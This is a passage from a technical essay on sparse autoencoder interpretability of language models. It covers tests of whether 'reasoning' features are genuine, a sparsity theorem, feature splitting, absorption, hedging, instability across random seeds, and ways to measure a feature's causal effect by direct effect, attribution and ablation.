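The position of the tokens is a more serious concern. In the configuration Ma and colleagues used to compare the eight methods, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70 percent of the features. Normal prose doesn't start with three unconnected words, so some features may respond to the oddity rather than to the particular words. Inserting three random tokens in the same place would test this, but they describe no such control.

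### Counterexamples and paraphrases written by a model

A feature that ignores a few inserted words may still depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to the context-dependent features, testing at most 20 per configuration. The procedure worked as follows:

1. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts with the activation at each token, and proposed what the feature detects.
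2. It wrote five texts that fit this proposal but contained no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
3. It paraphrased five reasoning texts that strongly activated the feature. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.
4. It repeated these steps until it had three of each kind, or for at most ten rounds, and then judged what the feature represents.

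One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a solution that began by considering how many marbles a girl named Olivia has. An explanation generated by Gemini was that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to". The feature was also strongly active on text about unlocking a front door and wiping a table, as long as the text began with that phrase. It was inactive on a paraphrase of the solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and did the same addition. Other features responded to phrases of purpose such as "To reach the temple", words like "separately" and "individually", or first-person statements of what someone should do.

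Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features it examined from the other configurations.

The zero is less striking than it looks, because the search only has to find a few failures. If a feature gives the wrong answer on 10 percent of difficult texts of each kind, and Gemini writes 50 texts of each kind over ten rounds, the chance that it finds at least three failures of each kind, enough to reject the feature, is almost 80 percent.

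The speed of the search is stronger evidence. In figures covering 153 of the features, 75 percent of the searches ended within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. The feature in the example would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing that quickly. The thresholds also exclude narrow misses. Most of these features must therefore have failed often on the texts Gemini wrote. But those texts were designed to make the features fail, so the failure rate on ordinary text could be much lower.

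### What counts as reasoning

Gemini wrote the texts and also judged whether they contained reasoning, and some of its judgments are debatable. One text it judged to contain no reasoning describes someone assembling a bookshelf who works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for holes near the edge. That is practical planning, which *Beyond Token Scale* counts as a kind of reasoning, so a real planning feature should respond to it. Other examples much more clearly lack reasoning, such as "First, I need to catch my breath".

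Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and remove the concept itself. One text about the ethics of AI starts with the writer deciding which issues to consider, but its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection. The deliberation is gone, so even a genuine feature for deliberation should turn off. The paraphrase about Olivia's marbles is better evidence because it keeps the steps of the calculation.

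The definition is strict. The words "wait, but" are evidence that a text contains reasoning, so a feature that represents the likelihood of reasoning should respond somewhat to them. Under the criterion of non-spurious correlation, this response would count against the feature. The definition also suits a feature for reasoning in general better than one for a specific kind, such as backtracking or induction, which should be inactive on most reasoning.

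Ma and colleagues may have worsened this problem by truncating each reasoning text to 64 tokens. Such texts often open with a plan, which may be why so many rejected features responded to phrases like "First, I need to". Backtracking usually comes later, so the ranking was less likely to find features for it.

Ma and colleagues also didn't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected. They used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model but chose candidate features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore.

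Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They note that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Looking at groups of features doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the resulting changes in the set of active features did not match the changes in meaning as people would judge them.

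### Why sparsity can favor a cue

In Ma and colleagues' model of a reasoning passage, h = a·v₁ + b·g, an L1 penalty λ can keep the cue v₁ and lose nearly all of the varied part g, as described earlier. The theorem behind this result limits how much of the varied part survives, measured by squared length, when it is spread evenly over n directions:

average kept ≤ b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

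Here φ(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at u.

Since the directions are at right angles, the SAE can set each activation separately. The penalty shrinks each one by λ/2, and any that are smaller than λ/2 become zero. The varied part has n values of typical size b/√n, so more of them become zero as the number of directions grows.

Adding up what remains gives an exact formula,

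average kept = b² × 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)],

where Φ(u) is the share of the bell curve to the left of u. The theorem's limit is a simpler expression that is always larger. With λ = 0.4 and a = b = 1, the results are:

| Directions sharing the varied part | Typical value along each | Limit from the theorem | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | None (above 100%) | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 48% | 15% |
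| 100 | 0.1 | 5% | 1.2% |

The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 0.8² = 64 percent of its squared length. That is about four times the share that the varied part keeps with 25 directions, and more than 50 times the share it keeps with 100.

The difference comes from how widely the content is spread. When it is spread over only four directions, half of the varied part survives. The theorem isn't specific to reasoning and would apply equally to a recipe or a legal argument, if its content varied in the same way and it came with a fixed phrase.

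A real SAE learns its dictionary during training, so one with thousands of features could learn a direction for each of several common ways to reason. The theorem gives the SAE one direction for each dimension of variation and assumes that no combination of them is more common than any other.

The sparsity rule differs too. The SAE for the DeepSeek model uses an L1 penalty, but those for Gemma 3 use JumpReLU thresholds, which the theorem doesn't cover. A threshold would also remove many small values, so the idea may carry over, but the percentages don't. For TopK, Ma and colleagues prove that the share kept is at most

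(K/n) × (2 log(2n) + 2),

where K is the number of active features and log is the natural logarithm. With K = 100, this limit stays above 100 percent until the varied part is spread over more than 1,800 directions. At common settings, the TopK result may therefore rule out very little.

### How much context a feature reads

A follow-up to this work replaces the model as judge with a calculation. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how much a small change to each earlier token's embedding would change a feature's activation. They square these effects and divide them by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then compute the entropy in bits:

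nonlocality = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The score is 0 if one token has all the influence and 5 if 32 tokens share it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored at the low end, a feature for words that introduce a relative clause scored 3.2, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

Lin and colleagues repeated the token injection test on 100 candidates from the DeepSeek model at layer 19 and compared the resulting classes with this measure. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73 percent of the time. At three other layers, the figure was between 77 and 84 percent. The two methods work very differently, so their agreement suggests that the injection classes reflect a real property of the features.

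However, the gap between the classes is small. At layer 19, token-driven features averaged 4.38 bits, equivalent to equal influence from about 21 tokens, and context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits, equivalent to about 26. Most "token-driven" features therefore depend on far more than one word, even though a few inserted words can activate them.

Lin and colleagues also improved the paraphrase test. A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words, so a feature may stay active because of those words. They therefore added a version with the original tokens in random order, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. For both versions, they computed

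retention = (activation on the new text − activation on unrelated text) / (activation on the original − activation on unrelated text).

A feature's robustness is its median retention on paraphrases minus its median retention on shuffled texts. If a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase, 3 on the shuffled text and 0 on unrelated text, its robustness is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A negative result means that the feature depends more on the words than on the meaning.

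Median robustness rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. The correlation between robustness and nonlocality was only 0.27 over 96 features, so neither measure can replace the other. High nonlocality also doesn't show which concept a feature represents, since a feature for formal writing may depend on as much context as one for reasoning.

These results give little support for selecting features by vocabulary. Across 98 features, ReasonScore had a slightly negative correlation with nonlocality (−0.21), so features that scored higher for reasoning words did not tend to depend on more context.

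Researchers still disagree about how to describe such features. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), published after the work of Ma and colleagues, cites ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms. Lamsiyah and colleagues are more careful in their October 2026 survey. They say that reasoning-associated features change a model's reasoning, but add that tests with cues and paraphrases can cast doubt on the "reasoning" label. Their description fits the evidence better, because a feature can affect how a model reasons without representing reasoning.

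### Four kinds of text

The same design works for any concept that comes with a cue. It needs texts with both, with the concept alone, with the cue alone and with neither. An ordinary contrast set contains mostly texts with both or neither, so it can't show whether a feature responds to the concept or to the cue. The table shows four invented features on texts about backtracking, where the cue is "wait".

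| Feature responds to | Both | Backtracking only | "Wait" only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Backtracking | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Wait" when it signals backtracking | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Either one, and more to both | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

All four features separate "both" from "neither" almost perfectly. The effect of the concept is the average increase from adding backtracking, with and without the word present. For the backtracking feature, this is ((5.5 − 0.4) + (5.0 − 0.1)) / 2 = 5.0, and the effect of the word, computed the same way, is 0.4. The last two features both have an effect of 3.0 for the concept and 3.0 for the word, although they behave differently. A report should therefore give all four averages instead of a single summary.

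The four versions should differ as little as possible in everything else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for grammar, with 32,000 prompts built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each singular or plural. In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", changing "key" to "keys" requires a different verb form, but changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" does not. The prompts in each comparison have the same number of tokens and corresponding words at the same positions, so length and position can't explain a difference.

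Reasoning passages can't be matched so exactly, but a researcher can keep their subject and approximate length the same. For the texts with only the cue, it makes sense to use the tokens that most strongly activate the candidate feature as well as the obvious words, in sentences where they fit naturally. Putting random words in the same places shows how much of the response comes from the insertion itself. Someone who can't see the activations should then check whether the concept is present or absent, using a definition written beforehand. Otherwise, the researcher could count cases like the bookshelf either way after seeing the results.

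The final test also needs wording that wasn't used to choose the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate templates and words for choosing features and for testing them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a task in which a model has to work out which of two people receives an object. It varies the wording by replacing content words, using new names and rewriting the sentence frame. With new places and objects, the model still solved the task, and the effects of removing single features stayed broadly similar, though they varied more for some features than for others.

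Finally, the researcher should set the feature's activation threshold using ordinary text and count how often the feature is active in each of the four groups, instead of stopping after a few failures. With 100 passages in a group, a detection rate of 66 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a feature that is usually active on backtracking without "wait" from one that almost never is, but too small to choose between features with detection rates of 66 and 70 percent.

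## Splitting, absorption and features that change with the random seed

Texts that separate a concept from its cues can show what one feature responds to, but not whether the feature belongs to the model or to one particular SAE. Training another SAE on the same layer with a different width, L0 or random seed often produces different features for the same concept.

### One concept, eleven features

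Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. In the largest dictionary, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is close to features for other places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

Splitting makes it harder to find a single feature for a concept. For example, several features could divide the passages about San Francisco equally among them, without overlapping or responding to anything else.

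| Features sharing the concept | Sensitivity of each | AUC of each | AUC of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 9% | 0.55 | 1.00 |

With eleven features, each falls below the minimum AUC of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required for candidates. A feature for American cities that is active on every San Francisco passage and 30 percent of the other passages would score 0.85 and rank above all eleven. The search would then return a feature that is too broad, even though the dictionary covers the concept perfectly.

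Some splits are easy to understand. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". Other splits follow no recognizable pattern. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a case in GPT-2 small in which a property with only two possible values is split across at least ten features. Each feature is active on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlap, and nobody can tell what the prompts in a set have in common.

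To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. Adding the second feature raised the score sharply for the letter "L" but hardly changed it for "N".

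### Why a general feature goes silent

Splitting spreads a concept over several features. In absorption, a general feature remains but doesn't activate in some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead.

The L1 penalty rewards absorption. Let "landmark" be the direction (1, 0) and "Golden Gate Bridge" be (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. A passage about Alcatraz gives the vector (1, 0). A passage about the bridge gives (1, 1), because the bridge is also a landmark. If each concept has its own feature, the bridge passage needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. The SAE can instead point the bridge feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). A single activation of √2 = 1.41 then reconstructs (1, 1), and the landmark feature can stay off. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.

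The landmark feature also has to turn off for the bridge. Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, giving 1 for Alcatraz and 0 for the bridge. The feature's direction is still (1, 0), so someone who inspects only the directions would see a perfect landmark feature.

The merger adds no reconstruction error because the bridge is always a landmark. If some passages gave (0, 1), the diagonal feature could at best reconstruct them as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Absorption is therefore most likely when one concept is a special case of another, as many of the concepts people search for are.

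Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When a specific direction occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general one into the specific one and still recovered the two unrelated directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs on parent and child concepts in larger simulations. At most 3.6 percent of the true directions had their own close match in any run, and the SAEs did not merge the concepts in pairs either.

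### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words, which anyone can check. They gave the model prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the activation vectors at the word, then chose the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the classifier's.

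None of the SAEs did as well as the classifiers. With a low L0, the letter features tended to be specific but not sensitive, and with a high L0, it was the other way round.

One feature at layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000, seemed to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and the classifier labelled it correctly. Instead, a feature for the word "short" and variants such as "SHORT" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the "S" feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

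The researchers then checked whether the model used this contribution. Zeroing the "short" feature affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. When they first removed the part of its direction that pointed along the classifier's direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" feature was carrying the information about the first letter.

The main feature's strongest examples would not reveal this gap. The Arabic-script feature had a similar gap on the prefix "al-", where another feature was active instead.

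Chanin and colleagues also measured how common absorption is. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the classifier got it right, every letter feature missed it, and a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. That feature also had to point at least slightly along the classifier's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several features share the absorbed content or the main feature is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17, where attention has already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the rates are specific to first-letter spelling and this way of measuring it, so they don't show how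 often a feature for landmarks or deception fails to activate.

### When the dictionary is too narrow

A wider dictionary tends to have more absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE too narrow to have a feature for each of the model's concepts merges parts of correlated ones. The reconstruction error causes this merging, so it would happen even without a sparsity penalty.

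Suppose the dictionary has only one feature to represent two concepts, landmarks in the direction (1, 0) and travel writing in the direction (0, 1). Of ten passages, six have only a landmark, three have both and one has only travel writing. If the feature points exactly at landmarks, it misses the travel writing in four passages, for a total squared error of 4. Tilting it about 25 degrees toward travel writing lowers the total to 2.6, but the feature then activates at 0.42 on travel writing with no landmark. If the two concepts had never occurred together, pointing exactly at landmarks would have given the lowest error.

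Hedging and absorption can both put "landmark" content into another feature's direction, but they produce different errors. In these examples, absorption makes the landmark feature miss the Golden Gate Bridge, while hedging makes it respond weakly to travel writing. Changing the dictionary's width is unlikely to remove both problems, because hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wider ones.

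### When L0 is wrong

An SAE can also learn wrong features if its L0, the average number of features it activates per input, is too low or too high. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a simulation in which 11 true features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was wrong to some degree, because the SAE mixed features that tend to occur together. Too low an L0 can also make a learned feature include a negative amount of another feature that rarely occurs with it. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of the features it learned were still correct.

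This suggests that setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low, but the rule isn't reliable. In the experiment described earlier, TopK SAEs recovered far fewer of the 128 known directions with k = 50 than with k = 20.

An SAE with the correct width and L0 can still miss most concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,200 concepts, with 20 active on average, and gave four kinds of SAE a width of 3,200 and an L0 of 20. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them and the other three kinds almost none. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones.

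### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the seed affects which features an SAE learns. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the seed.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M and dictionaries of 32,768 features, 42 percent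 of the features were shared, compared with 30 percent for Llama 3 8B and 131,072 features.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features were hard to describe, but some had clear labels that predicted their activations well, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone searching for that concept could find a feature in one SAE and none in another that differed only in its random seed.

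The fraction of features shared across random seeds fell with wider dictionaries and higher values of k, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similar direction. On average, about 75 percent did. This figure isn't comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia, because they didn't require the encoder weights to match and used a different model and part of the layer.

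They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. The table shows some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 features.

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
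| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable features and the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU seems a reasonable compromise because, at a similar L0, it has about a third as many unstable features as TopK and explains nearly the same variance.

### What the unstable features have in common

Unstable features were more often surface-form features. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic labels of 38.9 percent of unstable features and 11.3 percent of stable ones. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the lower firing rate.

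But unstable features can reflect real structure in the model. Suppose the model represents a property, such as the time of year, as a position on a circle, which takes up a two-dimensional plane. An SAE can cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might give 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the three counts as a match, even though both sets cover the same plane.

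Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Those 20 recurred only about 25 percent of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs spanned nearly the same space. But that space has an effective size of about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

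### More training data

Training on more data makes features more repeatable, up to a point. In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict matching as Paulo and Belrose.

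| Training tokens | Matched features, BatchTopK | Matched features, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions were already very close to the reference's, but most features still had no strict match. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a longer training run would give the same features.

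The examples also show why the similarity threshold matters. In one pair with similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its match responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

### Is there a right set of features?

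Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find one correct list of a model's features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). If a model had such a set of features, a good enough SAE should find it.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add features from a larger dictionary for the same layer. If a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger dictionary's error.

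Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of an existing dictionary. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of about four more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

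Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in October 2026. When they tested their theory of atomic features, about 70 percent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one measures overlap as a share of the small dictionary and the other as a share of the large one. Seventy percent of the small dictionary's 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is only 2 percent of the large dictionary's 131,072. The large dictionary can therefore contain nearly all of the small one's features and still consist almost entirely of new ones. The theory also predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, as Leask and colleagues found.

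Leask and colleagues expect a larger dictionary to contain more combinations, such as "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", because a combination needs one active feature instead of two. Peng and colleagues instead expect the combinations to separate again once the dictionary is wide enough and has enough active features. Their best example of this is a feature for words that start with "a". The table shows how often the closest feature in each dictionary was active on words with four different beginnings.

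| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature breaks up in the middle dictionary and returns in the largest, which also has a separate feature for each of the four beginnings. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip in the middle dictionary disappeared. So the main cause of this split may have been too few active features (too low an L0) rather than the dictionary's width.

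A difference in sparsity might explain the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed more features to be active at once as their dictionaries grew, raising k from 32 to 128. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used, the average number of active features (L0) stayed between 35 and 44 while the width increased from 768 to 98,304. The largest of these may have been too sparse to represent "blue" and "square" separately. Neither study tested this directly, and the models differ too. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream at individual tokens, while Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts.

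For now, the evidence supports a modest version of the atomic theory, in which SAEs repeatedly find many of the same common features, but it doesn't justify treating a whole dictionary as the model's list of concepts. The seed results are the strongest reason for caution because they come from residual streams and MLPs, where most concept searches take place.

### Checking a candidate in more than one SAE

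Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. It also helps to look for a candidate feature's match in a narrower and a wider dictionary, comparing directions and activations on the same texts. If the match in the narrower dictionary responds to all of San Francisco and the candidate only to Alcatraz, the candidate is probably one part of a split.

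Comparing seeds usually means training new SAEs, because open releases rarely include more than one seed. Even three extra runs are informative, because a feature that recurs in half of all runs would appear in all three only one time in eight. But SAEs from one release may not be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so agreement between SAEs from different layers could partly reflect that shared seed.

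A feature that recurs across runs can still have errors. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so a landmark feature could recur in all of them and miss the Golden Gate Bridge each time. To find such gaps, the researcher can collect passages that contain the concept but don't activate the candidate feature, then list the features that are active there. If one of them is active in many of these passages, it belongs in a group with the candidate.

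The group then needs the same tests as a single feature, on texts that weren't used to choose its members. False activations can add up across the group, so if each of eleven features is active on 0.1 percent of unrelated tokens, the group could be active on as many as 1.1 percent. A small group also can't fix every case of absorption, because "starts with S" may be spread over features for hundreds of individual words.

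Groups of features also help compare SAEs trained with different seeds. Two SAEs may divide the same plane along different directions, so no single feature in one matches a feature in the other. If a small group from each SAE detects the same held-out passages, the concept is repeatable across seeds even though the individual features differ.

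## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A feature can activate on every paraphrase of a concept, recur in every SAE, and still have no effect on what the model writes. This can happen because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation vector, including information that no later layer uses. The tests so far can't detect this because they only compare the feature's activation with the text.

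Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could consistently respond to something and have no function. Suppose the vector is (4, 2), where the first number represents a mention of a bridge and the second represents the past tense. If the later layers compute the next verb from the vector's dot product with (0, 1), the result is 2 with or without the bridge. The SAE can still learn a perfect bridge feature, but setting it to zero would not change the verb. A feature can also matter at one token and not at the next. For example, attention might use the bridge feature at the token "Bridge" but not at the tokens after it, where the feature is still active.

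Researchers test whether a feature has a function by computing its direct effect on the next-token scores, estimating its total effect with a gradient, removing the feature (ablation), or changing its strength (steering).

### Direct effect on next-token scores

The residual stream is a running total, so what a feature adds at one layer is still there at the end unless later layers cancel it. The unembedding then turns it into scores. Leaving aside the rescaling that comes just before the unembedding, a feature's direct effect on the score of token t is

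direct effect = fᵢ (dᵢ · uₜ),

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and uₜ is the unembedding's list of numbers for t. If the activation is 4 and the product of the two lists is 0.5, the feature raises the token's score by 2. Finding the tokens that a feature raises most takes one matrix multiplication and no text at all.

This method misses everything a feature does through later layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the method to classify the features of several models. A feature passed if its ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged across layers, 24.0 percent of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through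 each model. The pattern across layers is less sensitive to the thresholds. More features passed in the first and last layers than in the middle, where most concept searches take place.

To check the predictions, they removed 100 of the passing features per layer, each on the text that activated it most strongly. Removing a passing feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the passing features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

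A feature can matter a great deal without promoting any recognizable word, because it can act through attention instead. Attention weights earlier tokens by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices and selected the features with the most focused predicted effects. Removing a feature selected for its predicted effect on queries typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature at the same position.

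### Attribution by gradient

Attribution estimates a feature's total effect, including what passes through later layers. The researcher first chooses a quantity m to explain, usually the score of one answer minus the score of another. The gradient g lists how fast m changes when each number in the activation vector changes. The estimate is then

attribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · g).

If the activation is 4 and dᵢ · g is 0.3, the feature contributes about 1.2 to the first answer's lead. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, which lets us compute the attributions of all active features.

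The estimate assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change in activation all the way down to zero, and this assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a later neuron might pass on the feature's activation only up to a maximum of 3. When the activation is 4, a small change to it doesn't affect the neuron's output, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing the feature would lower the neuron's output by 3.

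*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) reduced this error by averaging the gradient over ten points between the feature's original value and its replacement, a method called integrated gradients. In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the eight points below 3, so the average gradient is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, close to the true 3. In Pythia-70M, simple attribution was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, but they need about ten times as many passes, and researchers have to compute them separately for layers that depend on each other.

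### Ablation

Ablation measures the effect directly. The researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector,

x − fᵢdᵢ,

runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with what it was before. This includes any nonlinear effects, but takes a separate run for each active feature at each position. A prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features on each would need 2,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to choose which features to ablate.

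The two runs being compared must differ only in the feature. Suppose an answer leads by 5 in the original model, by 4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the vector, and by 3.5 when the reconstruction also leaves out the feature. The feature's effect is 0.5, the difference between the last two leads. Comparing the last lead with the original gives 1.5, because it adds 1 from reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the full reconstruction as the baseline. Subtracting the feature from the original vector, as in the formula above, also avoids it.

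Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses if another feature provides the same information. When a concept is split across two features and either one is enough to produce the answer, removing only one may change nothing, although removing both would change the answer.

The effect can also differ from text to text. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts and recorded the changes in all next-token scores. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Few features pushed the scores in the same direction every time.

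One reason is that some features support an operation rather than carry a fixed piece of information. In one task, the model saw a random sequence of words twice and, the second time through, had to predict each next word by recalling what had followed the current word the first time. A feature that helps with copying would raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of another word in the next. Its average effect on any one token can therefore be small even if it matters in every text. Features of this kind mostly had scattered effects, while those associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions.

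### The Kobe Bryant example

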